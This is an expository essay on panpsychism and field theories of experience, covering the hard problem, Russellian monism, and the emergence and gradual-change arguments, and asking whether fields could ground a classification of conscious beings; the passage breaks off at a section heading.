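# Panpsychism and Field Theories of Experience as a Basis for Classifying Conscious Beings

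## What panpsychism says, and what a field is

Panpsychism is the view that experience is a basic feature of the physical world, present wherever the world's basic constituents are. Thales, in the sixth century BCE, thought magnets had minds because they move themselves, and Spinoza, Leibniz and William James held related views. Interest fell from the 1930s, when physicalism (the view that everything, including minds, is fundamentally physical) dominated Western philosophy of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, interest revived towards the end of the century, largely because physicalists had still not explained consciousness satisfactorily. Some panpsychists today place experience in particles. Others place it in fields, which are continuous quantities such as electric field strength, and a few expect that this would let scientists discover and classify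 experiencing beings that nobody now recognises.

### Experience and the hard problem

"Consciousness" can refer to wakefulness, attention or the ability to report what one sees, but panpsychists use the word more narrowly, to mean experience. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) wrote that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself, and most philosophers now use this definition. He was not asking what being a bat resembles. Experience in this sense is also called phenomenal consciousness, and an experiencing subject is a single being that has experiences.

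Nagel picked bats because hardly anyone doubts that they have experience, while their main sense, sonar, is unlike any human one. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects by mouth and hanging upside down in an attic, but that only shows what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. An observer can infer general types of experience, such as some version of pain or hunger, from the animal's build and behaviour, but Nagel thought humans cannot conceive the specific character of bat experience. He also had no doubt that experience occurs elsewhere in the universe in forms humans could not imagine. If he is right, there may be many unfamiliar kinds of experiencing beings to classify, and we may be able to describe each only in outline.

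*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) divides the problems of consciousness into easy and hard ones. The easy problems are to explain how a system performs functions such as telling stimuli apart, pooling information, controlling behaviour and reporting its own states. Chalmers expected them to take a century or two, but called them easy because finding the mechanism that performs a function fully explains it. For example, once biologists had shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, nobody could sensibly ask why it was also a gene. The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with experience. Someone who knew exactly how the brain picks out red light, and how that leads a person to say "red", could still ask why seeing red feels like anything. Chalmers argues that finding more mechanisms would not answer this question, because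 mechanisms explain only functions.

Chalmers proposed treating experience as basic, the way physicists treat mass, charge and space-time, instead of trying to derive it. The precedent was electromagnetism, which nineteenth-century physicists could not explain with the mechanical processes they already had, so Maxwell and others added charge and electromagnetic forces to the list of fundamental things. A basic property needs basic laws, and for experience these would be psychophysical laws, which specify which physical states go with which experiences. Chalmers called this 1995 position "naturalistic dualism". It is not yet panpsychism, because experience could be as fundamental as charge and still occur only in brains, if the laws attached it to nothing else.

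### Between physicalism and dualism

Panpsychism appeals mainly to people who are dissatisfied with both of the usual views, physicalism and dualism. Physicalists hold that the physical facts settle all the facts about experience. The standard objection is that we can coherently conceive of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, and if a zombie is even possible, the physical facts don't settle all the facts about experience. Dualists accept that conclusion and treat experience as something over and above the physical. They then have to explain how a pain can move an arm when physics already seems to supply a sufficient physical cause.

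Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, argues that materialists and dualists each have a good argument against the other, and offers panpsychism as a way out. If experience is already among the properties of basic matter, we don't need to explain how brain tissue creates it from matter that has none, and it can have effects as part of physics instead of interfering from outside. That leaves the question of how experience could be part of physics without physicists having noticed. Chalmers is "by no means confident" that panpsychism is true, and not confident that it is false either.

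Panpsychism is a minority view. Surveys suggest that slightly more than half of academic philosophers support physicalism and about a third reject it, according to Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?*, and panpsychism is only one of the alternatives open to those who reject it. The article covers a 2023 workshop on panpsychism where the physicist Sean Carroll unofficially led the opposition. Carroll compared consciousness with the large-scale properties of a gas. A gas has pressure and temperature at the large scale but only molecules and forces at the small scale, and nobody regards the difference as a failure of physics. The dispute is over whether experience can be explained in the same way as pressure. Pressure is a matter of what a gas does to its container, so an account of the moving molecules covers all of it, but Chalmers claims that an account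 of what a brain does leaves experience out.

Contemporary panpsychists rarely believe that everything has a mind, although the word "panpsychism" literally means this and critics often attack the claim. Chalmers takes panpsychism to be the thesis that some fundamental physical entities have experience, which he reads as requiring that all members of some basic type, such as all photons, have it. This does not require numbers or cities to have minds. The usual example is a rock, whose fundamental parts may have experience although the rock has no mind, much as every member of a football crowd has a mind although the crowd, on most views, has none.

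Panpsychists do not claim that electrons have hopes or worries. Pancognitivism, the view that thought is everywhere, has no serious following now. Seeing red is a much simpler experience than following a train of thought, and Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be much simpler still. He adds that saying much more than this would take a proper panpsychist theory of consciousness, which nobody has.

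### Varieties of the view

Panprotopsychists think the basic constituents of matter have properties that are not experiences but make up experience when suitably arranged. An ordinary physicalist could accept this, since physicalists also think that unconscious ingredients add up to conscious brains. Chalmers therefore adds two conditions. The special properties must be distinct from the structural ones that physics describes, and someone who knew all the facts about them and about the structure could in principle work out what it is like to be the resulting creature. Many panprotopsychists say that nobody has any idea what these properties are. The philosopher Sam Coleman has defended a more definite answer, that they are qualities like those in our sensations but without anyone to feel them. On his view, redness, for example, exists in matter unexperienced until it comes to play the right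 role in an organism's mental life.

Panpsychists also differ over where the basic experience is. Micropsychists attribute it to the smallest constituents of matter. Cosmopsychists attribute it to the universe as a whole, or to a field that fills it, and treat human minds as deriving from that. Cosmopsychism draws on the view, held by some philosophers, that parts exist because the whole does, and the largest whole is the universe. Most people assume the reverse, for example that a table exists because its particles do. Cosmopsychists need not think that the universe is God or that it thinks at all. Its experience could be "a gigantic mess", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Chalmers uses the word "microphysical" throughout his definitions but does not require fundamental entities to be small, so a field as large as the cosmos would qualify.

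Panpsychists also disagree about how the basic experiences relate to those of people and animals. On constitutive panpsychism, the large experience consists of the small ones. The encyclopedia compares this to a party at Bill's house, which consists of his friends drinking and dancing there and is not a further thing that their drinking and dancing causes. In the same way, a person's experience would consist of certain particles with their simple experiences, arranged and interacting as they are in a brain. On emergent panpsychism, the small experiences produce a new one by a law of nature, and the new one is a fundamental addition to the world. Some emergentists think the small subjects continue to exist beneath the new one. Others, including William Seager and Hedda Hassel Mørch, think they fuse into the new subject and cease to exist.

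Constitutive panpsychists face the hardest version of the combination problem, which is to explain how simple experiences or subjects could make up a complex one. Emergentists avoid part of this problem, but their view is at more risk of conflicting with the evidence, because we would expect a new fundamental thing in the brain to make some observable difference there. The philosopher David Papineau has argued that there is no sign of one in neuroscience or cell biology.

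The choice also affects classification. If the large experience consists of the small ones, and reasoning could uncover the connection, then complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement would be enough to work out what the whole experiences. If a law produces new subjects, that law is a separate fact about nature. We would have to discover it from cases where it operates, and the only cases anyone can be sure of are humans and creatures fairly like them.

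### Fields

In physics, a field is a quantity that has a value at every point in a region of space. The temperature in a room is a familiar example, with a single number at each point that may change over time. The velocity of the water in a river is also a field, but it takes three numbers at each point because velocity has a direction as well as a size.

The electromagnetic field takes six. Richard Feynman, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, introduces it through the force on a charged particle:

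F = q(E + v × B)

Here q is the particle's charge and v its velocity. E, the electric field, pushes on the charge whether or not it is moving. B, the magnetic field, pushes only on a moving charge, and at right angles to its motion. E and B are arrows with three components each, and the six numbers at a point summarise everything that all the other charges in the universe do to a particle there. The numbers still apply when the particle is gone, since they give the force that a charge would feel if someone put one back. In this sense, for Feynman, there is still "something" in the empty space.

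The six numbers change continuously, and changes in some of them cause changes in the others. A changing magnetic field produces an electric field that circulates around it, and a changing electric field produces a circulating magnetic field. Because each field regenerates the other, a disturbance such as light can travel through empty space, with charges needed only at its source.

The electromagnetic field has no natural edges, which should worry anyone who wants to locate experience in it. The field of a single charge at rest weakens with the square of the distance but never quite reaches zero, and the fields of several charges add together. The field of one brain therefore continues into the field of the next and into that of nearby wiring. The division of the field into electric and magnetic parts is also a problem, because it depends on who is measuring. In Feynman's example, two charges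 move side by side at the same speed, and a stationary observer measures a magnetic field around them that an observer moving with them does not. A psychophysical law that tied experience to the magnetic part alone would thus give different answers for different observers, which is a good reason to distrust it.

In the classical physics described so far, fields act on particles, which are a separate kind of thing. In lecture notes at the University of Cambridge, the physicist David Tong points out that classical physicists took electrons to be elementary pieces of matter and light to be a ripple in a field, yet quantum experiments show the two behaving in very similar ways. Quantum field theory accounts for this by treating both as ripples in fields. Each type of fundamental particle has a field that extends through all of space, and a particle is an excitation of that field, meaning a ripple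 with a definite bundle of energy. Photons are excitations of the electromagnetic field, and electrons are excitations of an electron field. An article from Oxford University Press (2017) puts the number of fundamental types of field at about 20.

Tong gives two reasons for taking fields as primary. The first is that particles are not permanent. When physicists smash together two gold nuclei, each with 197 protons and neutrons, up to 10,000 particles can come out, and a theory with a fixed number of particles cannot describe this. The second is that particles of one type are exactly alike. A proton from a supernova 8 billion light years away is identical to one just produced in an accelerator. This would be a remarkable coincidence if protons were made separately, but it is to be expected if they are all ripples in the same underlying fields.

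A quantum field is harder to picture than a classical one because it does not have a definite number at each point. Physicists instead assign each point an operator, a mathematical object they use to calculate the probabilities of measurement results. The lecture notes call the field-first view "the most useful", which is weaker than calling it true, but in *What is Quantum Field Theory?*, a University of Cambridge page for the general public, Tong states flatly that the building blocks of nature are not particles. If he is right, a panpsychist who attributes experience to whatever is fundamental should attribute it to the electron field rather than to individual electrons, and would be speaking loosely in saying that electrons have experience.

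### Three questions

The writer Annaka Harris has combined these ideas for a popular audience. In *Lights On*, Harris asks whether consciousness could be an irreducible property of the universe, alongside those that physicists study. Closer to Truth's *A. Harris's Panpsychism as Fundamental Field* quotes Harris's suggestion that we think of consciousness as like spacetime, "a fundamental field that's everywhere". In a 2025 essay, *Consciousness is fundamental*, Harris complains that scientists can locate experience only where something reports it, which favours creatures similar to us. Nobody can tell whether a snail's movements or a kidney's processes involve any experience.

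This view combines several claims, which raise three separate questions. Is experience a basic feature of the physical world? If so, does it belong to fields? Harris's wording leaves open whether experience would be a new field or an aspect of the fields physicists already know. And if experience is both basic and in fields, could anyone use that to find and classify the beings that have experience?

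Finding and classifying conscious beings would take psychophysical laws. By the standard Chalmers set in 1995, we should be able to infer from these laws which systems have experiences, which of their physical properties matter, and exactly what kind of experience each has. Panpsychism may not be needed for this. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on how to assess whether artificial systems are conscious, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) separate the hard problem from what they call the mapping problem, the question of which forms of organisation go with which experiences. They argue that researchers can work on the mapping problem while leaving most of the metaphysics open. If they are right, a physicalist or a dualist could build a classification too, and the case for basing one on fields has to rest on what fields in particular would add.

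## The argument that physics leaves out the inner nature of matter

If experience is a basic property of matter, it seems odd that physicists have never found it. Most panpsychists now answer with an argument from the 1920s that physicists describe little of what matter is. Bertrand Russell set out the main idea in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He thought physicists aim to discover only the "causal skeleton of the world", that is, what affects what and by how much. If so, their findings don't rule out that some brain processes are experiences in their inner nature. The physicist Arthur Eddington held a similar view. Leibniz and Schopenhauer were forerunners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz could find no inner nature for his basic elements except a mental one, and Schopenhauer concluded that will is the inner nature of everything because he believed that each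 of us knows our own self directly and finds will there.

Philosophers call the modern family of views Russellian monism. Its supporters think the properties underlying the structure physicists describe also account for consciousness. Panpsychists among them take these properties to be experiences, and panprotopsychists take them to be the ingredients of experience. Russell himself, however, recommended "complete agnosticism" about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties.

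The panpsychist argument runs as follows:

1. Physicists tell us what matter does. Their theories give its structure and the causal roles of its properties.
2. Something must have that structure and play those roles, so matter also has an inner nature.
3. We know one inner nature directly, namely our own experience, which belongs to the matter of our brains.
4. The simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter has an inner nature of the same general kind.

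The conclusion is that matter is probably experiential throughout. It is not certain, because the last step relies on simplicity, and a simple hypothesis can be false.

The philosopher Philip Goff is the best-known defender of the argument today. His *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* divides the view into a negative claim, that there is a gap in the scientific account, and a positive proposal, that consciousness fills it. On this proposal, an electron's mass is itself a form of experience, rather than a property the electron has in addition to experience, and physicists have worked out what that experience does.

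### Charge as an example

An electron's charge is about −1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. For a particle at rest, the Lorentz force law, quoted earlier, reduces to F = qE, so the charge determines how hard a given electric field pushes the particle. The field is just the force that would act on a unit of charge. We measure that force by how much it accelerates something with mass, and mass is resistance to acceleration, together with a tendency to attract other masses.

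An engineer can design a motor using these definitions without knowing anything else about charge. But they describe only what things do to other things, and leave open whether there is more to charge than pushing and pulling and, if so, what it is. In LSE's *Do Electrons Dream of Electric Sheep?* Goff calls this the "austerity thesis". Galen Strawson, another prominent panpsychist, calls it the "silence of physics". He argues that physicists state their results in numbers and equations, which can capture quantities and relations but not the stuff that has them.

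The argument works just as well for fields. The six numbers that describe the electromagnetic field at each point only give the force on a charge there, so, like the electron's charge, they don't reveal an inner nature. A panpsychist who thinks fields are more basic than particles can therefore replace "matter" with "fields" at every step.

One historical explanation for the gap is that Galileo deliberately stripped colours, smells and tastes out of matter and assigned them to the mind, so that the science of nature could be mathematical. Goff (2019), in *A Post-Galilean Paradigm*, says the success of physical science has made people forget its built-in limits. He wants a broader conception of science that includes consciousness, but he doesn't want physicists to work differently.

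People who reject panpsychism can still accept that physics reveals only an abstract mathematical structure. Feser (2022), in *Problems for Goff's panpsychism*, agrees with this but thinks Goff goes wrong in the later steps. Feser instead uses the point to support a philosophy of nature in the tradition of Aristotle. Lewtas (2014), in *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness*, argues that the physical, as physicalists must understand it, consists entirely of extrinsic properties, roughly those a thing has through its relations to others. Lewtas also holds that consciousness involves some intrinsic properties, and so concludes that physicalism is false, which a dualist would welcome. The disagreements specific to panpsychism start with the later steps of the argument.

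### Must structure have a bearer?

Some philosophers think that causal roles are all there is, a view called pan-dispositionalism or causal structuralism. On this view, someone who knows everything mass does knows everything that mass is. Goff thinks this makes explanation circular, and Russell complained that everything would "merely be each other's washing". Conscious Entities' *Intrinsic natures* (2017) summarises Goff's argument using the disposition to burn. We can explain it only through other dispositions, such as those to glow, get hot and produce ash, which we must then explain in the same way.

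The circle may not be vicious, however. A circular definition is useless to someone who knows none of the terms, but that is a problem for teaching and may not be one for the world. The rules of chess define a bishop entirely by what it may do among other pieces on a board, and nobody thinks they leave out what a bishop really is. A panpsychist can reply that in an actual game something always plays the bishop's role, such as a piece of wood or an image on a screen. That is true of chess, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also true of charge.

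In a 1928 criticism of Russell, the mathematician Max Newman gave a stronger reason to think that describing the world's structure is not enough. Suppose we can say only that some relations among the world's parts form a certain pattern. Any collection with the right number of members satisfies that description. Given thirty pebbles, for example, we can always pair them off in a way that copies the family tree of thirty people. The description therefore amounts to little more than a claim about how many things exist. To say more, we have to specify which relations we mean. This is a serious problem for the idea that the world is pure mathematical structure, but it doesn't establish that matter has an inner nature. A pan-dispositionalist can answer that the relations in question are causal, and that not every way of pairing things off is a causal relation.

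The most direct opponents are those structural realists who say that relations are fundamental and that objects are only nodes in a network of relations. They reject the demand for a bearer of these relations as a leftover from thinking about tables and stones. They often take this to be the lesson of modern physics, and the philosopher Walter Veit, a critic of Goff, says in the same spirit that his ontology "falls out of our best science". In *Heaven Save Us from Metaphysics in Denial*, on the blog footnotes2plato, a follower of the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead replies that science yields only models with predictive success, and that getting from a model to what exists always takes a philosophical step. That seems right, and it counts against both sides, because the absence of a bearer from the equations does not show whether one exists.

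Goff has a fallback argument in case a world of pure dispositions is coherent. He says a world with inner natures is coherent too, and that we should choose between the two by their theoretical advantages. The main advantage he has in mind is that inner natures might explain consciousness. This version of the argument is more defensible, but it makes the case for inner natures depend on whether the rest of the theory does explain consciousness.

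Panpsychists rarely discuss a possible compromise, in which electrons and some quarks have inner natures and everything else is purely dispositional and gets its place in the world by interacting with them. Then not everything would be defined only by its relations to other things, and the theory would need fewer inner natures than panpsychism does. Experience would be basic but would occur in only some kinds of matter.

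### Knowing experience from the inside

The argument also needs the claim that, in our own case, we know what something is and not only what it does. A pain causes people to wince and take painkillers, but the person in pain also knows how it feels, and panpsychists say that the pain is this feeling. Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish reply that introspection misrepresents experience. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit asks why people who rely on introspection disagree so much about experience if introspection reveals its essence. He thinks scientists may revise the concept of experience as they revised the concepts of energy and life.

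Goff and Veit argued about this in February 2026. Veit, who works on animal consciousness at the University of Reading, had published a reply to Goff on whether science will ever explain consciousness. Goff responded in the comments, and they argued for five days. Veit collected the exchange that December in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (Veit, 2026), where he doubts that there was "a real winner".

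Goff denied holding two views that Veit had attributed to him, that introspection is infallible and that we know from the inside what consciousness is like in every creature. He then argued that a neuroscientist blind from birth will never know what it is like to see red, however much she learns about the brain, so science conducted from the outside cannot discover everything about that experience. Veit answered that she could learn something about it, much as Donald Griffin and other bat researchers have a better idea than most of us of what it is like to be a bat. Goff agreed that she could learn a lot about the quantitative structure of colour experience (which colours are more alike, for instance), but asked whether she would know the qualitative character of red.

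This is Goff's strongest point, and the bat researchers do not answer it. Veit's example shows that knowledge from the outside comes in degrees, but Goff only has to show that some of it is always missing. Physicalists have a better reply, which Goff acknowledges is the most popular one. They say that when the neuroscientist gains her sight, she gets a new concept of a brain state she could already describe, and that the state has no extra property that her science missed. If this is right, seeing red acquaints us with a brain state without revealing its inner nature, and the panpsychist has no sample of an inner nature to generalise from.

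Veit's strongest point is a dilemma. Either scientists never really explain anything, including things that have nothing to do with consciousness, or they sometimes do explain the fundamental nature of things. If the chemistry of H₂O leaves out the inner nature of water, and we still say that chemists have explained water, then an explanation apparently doesn't need to include a thing's inner nature. It is then unclear why an explanation of pain would need to.

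Goff could accept that chemists have not told us the inner nature of water, since he already believes this about all matter. He would treat pain differently because we seem to know its inner nature independently of science, whereas nobody has independent knowledge of water's inner nature that would show the chemistry to be incomplete. So the dilemma is not fatal, but it shows that the general point about physics does little by itself to support panpsychism. The argument depends almost entirely on whether we know our experiences from the inside in the way Goff thinks we do.

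His concession matters here. People can be wrong about the details of their experience and still be right that they have it, and panpsychists usually say that this basic knowledge is more certain than any result in science. But "I know the inner nature of some of the matter in my head" is a much stronger claim than "I certainly have experiences", and people who make mistakes in introspection have less authority on the stronger claim.

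In *Is consciousness everywhere?*, Veit (2026) compares panpsychists with creationists, arguing that both treat unfinished science as failed science. That may be fair to some enthusiasts, but it isn't a good objection to Russell's argument, which is about the kind of description physicists give and would still apply if physics were finished.

### From brains to everything else

If we do know the inner nature of some matter, we can ask whether the rest is the same. Strawson says that physics cannot settle whether all matter is experiential or only some of it is, and that it is simpler to suppose there is one kind of stuff. Goff compares physics to a black and white drawing that philosophers have to colour in. We know the colour of one part, the brains of organisms, and Goff thinks it most sensible to use "the same pen" for everything else.

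Thomas Nagel gave a reason to think that the matter in brains is representative of matter in general. Human bodies are made of ordinary atoms, and a body could in principle be built by rearranging the atoms in enough books, bricks or peanut butter. If the carbon in a brain has an experiential inner nature, it presumably had one when it was in bread. Otherwise its inner nature changed after the bread was eaten, and that change would need explaining.

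Conscious Entities' *Simply Panpsychism* (2016) objects that simplicity favors the conclusion that only Goff is conscious. He has immediate knowledge of only one inner nature, his own, and on his account observable physics is irrelevant to inner natures. The objection goes too far if simplicity means uniformity, because a world where only one of many similar brains has an inner life is not uniform. But it does show that "simplest" can mean either the fewest experiencers or the fewest kinds of thing, and that panpsychists need the second meaning.

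Even then, brains may be a worse sample than Nagel's example suggests. The Standard Model of particle physics contains 17 types of particle, but a brain consists almost entirely of up quarks, down quarks and electrons, along with the gluons and photons that carry forces between them. Ordinary matter of this sort makes up only about 5% of the universe. The rest is dark matter and dark energy, and physicists do not know what either is. Thinking in terms of fields does not help much, because the brain's activity involves only a few of them.

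Strawson replies that everything physical is energy, and that the forms of energy convert into each other. An electron and its antiparticle, the positron, can collide and become two photons. If there is a single underlying stuff, whatever is true of its inner nature in brains is true of it everywhere. The weak point is the idea that energy is a stuff. Physicists generally treat it as a quantity that stays constant through changes, which lets them compare lifting a weight with warming water, as James Joule did in the 1840s. The constant total does not show that some material passes from the electron and positron to the photons.

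The inner nature of matter could also be something unknown that is not experiential. Strawson can reply that anyone who believes in experience and adds a second, unknown kind of stuff has a more complicated theory than his. This reply works against people who think there are two basic kinds of stuff, but not against panprotopsychists, who also believe in one basic kind and say that experience consists of it. Or the inner nature of matter could be a power to cause experiences in creatures like us, with no experience in the matter itself. Simplicity doesn't settle whether panpsychism or one of these views is right. To rule them out, panpsychists need a separate argument that experience could not come from anything wholly without it.

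### Inner natures and causal powers

A further problem for the argument is how a thing's inner nature relates to what it does. How a panpsychist answers this question makes a large difference to whether anyone could classify experiences.

Goff has defended the view that inner nature and behaviour are independent, so that the same inner nature could go with different behaviour, and the same behaviour with different inner natures. If so, the differences between an electron and a photon are no evidence against panpsychism. But panpsychists wanted experience to have effects, and on this view it is hard to see what effects it has. If the inner nature of charge changed from one experience to another while every number in physics stayed the same, every experiment would come out as before.

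Strawson and Hedda Hassel Mørch tie experience to causal powers. According to Goff (2026), in *Rest in Peace John Heil*, Mørch holds that each experiential property essentially has certain causal powers, so that the feeling of pain is essentially linked to the disposition to avoid it. The late John Heil, who was not a panpsychist, defended the related view that every quality is identical with a power. Kadić (2017), in *The Grounding Problem for Panpsychism and the Identity Theory of Powers*, argues that panpsychists should adopt an identity theory of this kind because they cannot adequately explain how an experience could underlie and produce a power.

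This gives experience a causal role, but it also means that what physics describes becomes evidence about inner nature. If what a thing does depends on its inner nature, big differences in behaviour are some evidence of big differences in inner nature, and the basic particles behave very differently. Photons can share a quantum state, for example, but electrons cannot, and the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei, acts on quarks but not on electrons. So it is reasonable to suspect that some particles are experiential and others are not. A panpsychist can reply that all particles carry energy and obey laws, and that these shared features point to a shared general nature. That is possible, but the inference is no longer as easy as the argument suggested.

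The view that inner natures vary with physical behaviour is much more useful for classification, because physical differences might then be a guide to differences in experience. If inner natures vary independently of physical behaviour, no measurement of a field could reveal what experience it has, or whether it has any.

### Which matter, and in what units

Veit retells an anecdote about Goff and Dennett on a cruise off Greenland. Goff told Dennett that panpsychism contradicted nothing Dennett believed about physics or evolution, and only added an inner nature to the processes Dennett described. Dennett asked whether there was grant money for it and, when told there was, said it sounded attractive "because there's no work to do". Veit makes the same complaint using Dennett's term "chmess", a variant of chess that one could study forever without learning anything useful.

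The argument adds no new force or particle, so it needs no change to the known laws, but for the same reason those laws do not help to fill in the details. F = qE, for example, holds whatever the details are. Someone who accepts every step can say that matter is experiential in its inner nature. They still do not know whether the experience goes with mass, charge or something else, or whether twice as much charge means twice as much experience. They also do not know whether there is one experience for each electron, one for each point in the electron field, or one for the whole field.

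## The arguments that experience cannot come from what wholly lacks it

The argument from simplicity leaves open the possibility that the inner nature of matter is non-experiential and produces experience when suitably arranged. Some panpsychists think this is impossible. If they are right, experience must have been present in the ingredients of a brain before the brain formed.

### The emergence argument

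Thomas Nagel gave the argument its modern form in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has four premises:

1. Living things are complex material systems with no immaterial parts, and any matter, broken down far enough, could become part of one.
2. Mental states are real properties of living things.
3. All the properties of a complex organism follow intelligibly from the properties of its parts.
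4. Mental states do not follow intelligibly from physical properties alone.

If all four premises are true, basic matter must have further, non-physical properties that imply mental states when the matter is combined in the right way. Nagel called this panpsychism, but the premises don't require the further properties to be experiences, so a panprotopsychist could accept the whole argument.

Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, argues for the stronger conclusion that if shapes, masses, charges and motions are wholly non-experiential, no arrangement of them could amount to a feeling. He contrasts feeling with liquidity, the usual example of a new property. No single H₂O molecule is liquid, but a large number of them together are at the right temperature, because being liquid is just a matter of molecules sliding past each other instead of locking into a lattice. The hexagonal cells that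 form in a thin layer of oil heated from below can be explained in the same way. In both cases, we begin with shapes, masses, charges and motions and end with more of them.

Physicalists often reply that people used to say the same about life. Strawson answers by imagining a machine that duplicates a child atom by atom. He argues that we could explain all the duplicate's living functions, but not its experience, in terms of physics, chemistry and biology.

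Another reply is that basic matter is "proto-experiential", meaning that it has no experience but is suited to producing it. Strawson thinks this only renames the problem. He can't see how whatever makes the matter suited could be wholly non-experiential. If nothing makes it suited, then experience appears for no reason at all, which he calls brute emergence and compares to magic.

Strawson admits that he is relying on an intuition here, and he supports it mainly with an analogy. Suppose someone claims that things with no size at all, true mathematical points, make up things with size when they stand in the right relations. Strawson finds this absurd, and thinks that getting experience from the non-experiential is absurd in the same way. But he acknowledges that, on one widely held view, the basic particles are points. He rejects that view because he thinks there is no room at a point for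 anything to exist, and adds that anything associated with a field is spread out in space anyway. He may be right, but the analogy gives little support if we have to overrule some physicists on intuition before we can use it.

A more serious objection is that basic laws may connect non-experiential matter with experience. Strawson allows that the basic properties of matter may have no explanation. If an electron can have its charge for no reason, perhaps a law that gives certain brains experience can hold for no reason too. Chalmers proposed such laws in 1995. Strawson answers that brute emergence would be a miracle each time it happened. Since a miracle violates the laws of nature, he argues, emergence that was both brute and lawlike would be a contradiction. His reply doesn't work against someone who thinks the connection is itself a law, because an event that follows a law doesn't violate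 it.

His better answer is that experience would then come from matter plus an extra law, not from matter alone. That is correct, but physicalists cannot accept such a law, because it would be a basic fact about experience on top of the physical facts. They would have to argue instead, as Brian McLaughlin does in reply to Nagel, that we merely have two very different concepts of one brain state. Dualists can accept the law, so the emergence argument has little force against them. It is a problem for people who think that brains are wholly physical, that basic matter is wholly non-experiential and that experience is exactly what it seems to be.

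Even if we accept the emergence argument, it shows only that some basic physical things have experience. Strawson counts fields among the candidates, along with particles and strings. He notes that someone could propose that only things with electric charge are experiential, though he would "bet a lot" against such a division at the fundamental level of nature. A theory that puts experience in only one physical field would make a similar division. The argument neither rules out such a theory nor favors it over its rivals.

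### The argument from gradual change

The mathematician William Clifford wrote in 1874 that nobody can point to where in the line of descent consciousness entered. He concluded that even an amoeba has something of the same nature as our own consciousness, though inconceivably simpler. In 1890 William James added that it doesn't help to suppose that the first experience was very faint. He cited a girl in a novel who excuses her illegitimate baby by saying it was "a very small one". James was setting out the reasoning behind a theory he went on to criticise.

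A more exact version is in Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*. It is aimed at dualists who think that brains produce experience according to basic laws, the people whom the emergence argument hardly touches. Goff also assumes that vagueness is in language and not in the world. "Tall" is vague because nobody has fixed an exact cut-off for the word, but each person has an exact height. The argument can be put in five steps:

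1. It is never vague whether a thing has experience. Its inner life may be rich or poor, but it either has one or does not.
2. Some large objects have experience and others do not.
3. A series of tiny changes connects the two kinds. God could have turned Lot's wife into a pillar of salt one particle at a time, for example.
4. So at some place in the series, a slight change to one particle makes the difference between having experience and having none.
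5. It is deeply implausible that so slight a change could do this.

Goff concludes that these dualists should give up the second step and accept that all large objects have experience. Most panpsychists would not go that far, since it would mean that the pillar of salt has experience. In *A Wake Up Call*, Robinson denies that Goff's conclusion follows but agrees that dualists have to meet the challenge.

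Michael Tye, long an influential materialist, changed his position in 2021 for similar reasons. He now thinks that all matter has a basic ingredient of experience, which he calls consciousness*, and that it is never vague whether this ingredient is present. It can still be vague whether an animal has the right organisation to be conscious. A reviewer of his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds it hard to see how Tye escapes his own objections to physicalism and Russellian monism.

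In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) rejects the first step. He sees four options: nothing has experience, everything does, there is a sharp line between the things that have it and the things that don't, or there are borderline cases in which it is neither true nor false that a thing has experience. He argues for the last. A man can be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, because baldness depends on how much hair he has, which comes in degrees. The things that scientists propose as the basis of experience, such as how widely information is available across the brain or how flexibly an animal learns, also come in degrees. If having experience means having enough of one of these, we should expect borderline cases.

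The usual objection to borderline experience is that nobody can imagine it. If we ask what half-having an experience would be like, any answer describes a faint or confused experience, which is still an experience. Schwitzgebel replies that the question is unfair, because it asks for a definite description of what a state is like when it isn't definite that the state is like anything. He compares this with a schoolchild who doubts imaginary numbers because nobody can hold 3i pebbles. I think his reply shows that our failure to imagine borderline experience is not good evidence against it.

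It does not show that borderline experience exists. The case for borderline experience depends on experience having a graded basis, which dualists and panpsychists can deny.

### Falling asleep and growing in the womb

Sleep is a good test because people lose and regain experience most nights. If experience always switches on or off at an exact point, and the switch matters, we would expect other things to change at the same moment. When people wake, several things do change quickly: their eyes open, the electrical activity of the brain shifts, and they begin to form memories better. But Schwitzgebel points out that these changes mark the boundary between sleeping and waking, which isn't the boundary between experience and none, because dreams are experiences. The boundary between REM sleep, the phase with the longest and most story-like dreams, and other sleep doesn't fit either, because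 people also report dreams from the other phases.

Someone who believes that experience starts or stops at an exact moment could say that nothing else marks that moment. Then the arrival of experience makes almost no difference to memory, attention or behaviour, which is hard to accept if experience matters to what people do. Or they could say that the last experience before dreamless sleep is minimal, as if the visual field shrank to a grey dot that then went out. This is possible, but a brain falling asleep is a large and complicated system, and it would be surprising if it always passed through such a minimal state. Sleepers can't settle the question by watching for the moment, because that tends to keep them awake.

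The foetal case rests on the assumptions that a fertilised egg has no experience of its own and that a newborn baby does. Researchers have found no stage in between at which behaviour and brain activity all change at once, and even birth takes time. Schwitzgebel infers that there is probably a period of borderline experience, and that its timing and length depend on which theory of consciousness is correct.

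Panpsychism does not tell us when a foetus begins to have experiences of its own, even if the matter of the egg was experiential all along. If the egg's particles have experience but the egg as a whole does not, there is still a transition to a single subject, and that transition is either exact to the last particle or vague. Likewise, the particles in a sleeper's brain would go on having experiences all night while the person had none. Panpsychists avoid choosing between an exact and a vague transition only if they say that every collection of particles is a subject, however scattered. By Schwitzgebel's estimate, each particle in a human body would then belong to about 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ subjects.

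The argument from gradual change is weak support for panpsychism. If borderline subjects are possible, the argument's first step is false. If they are not, panpsychists avoid having to say when experience first appeared in the universe, but most of them, like everyone else, still have to say when a new subject begins.

### Chalmers's combined argument

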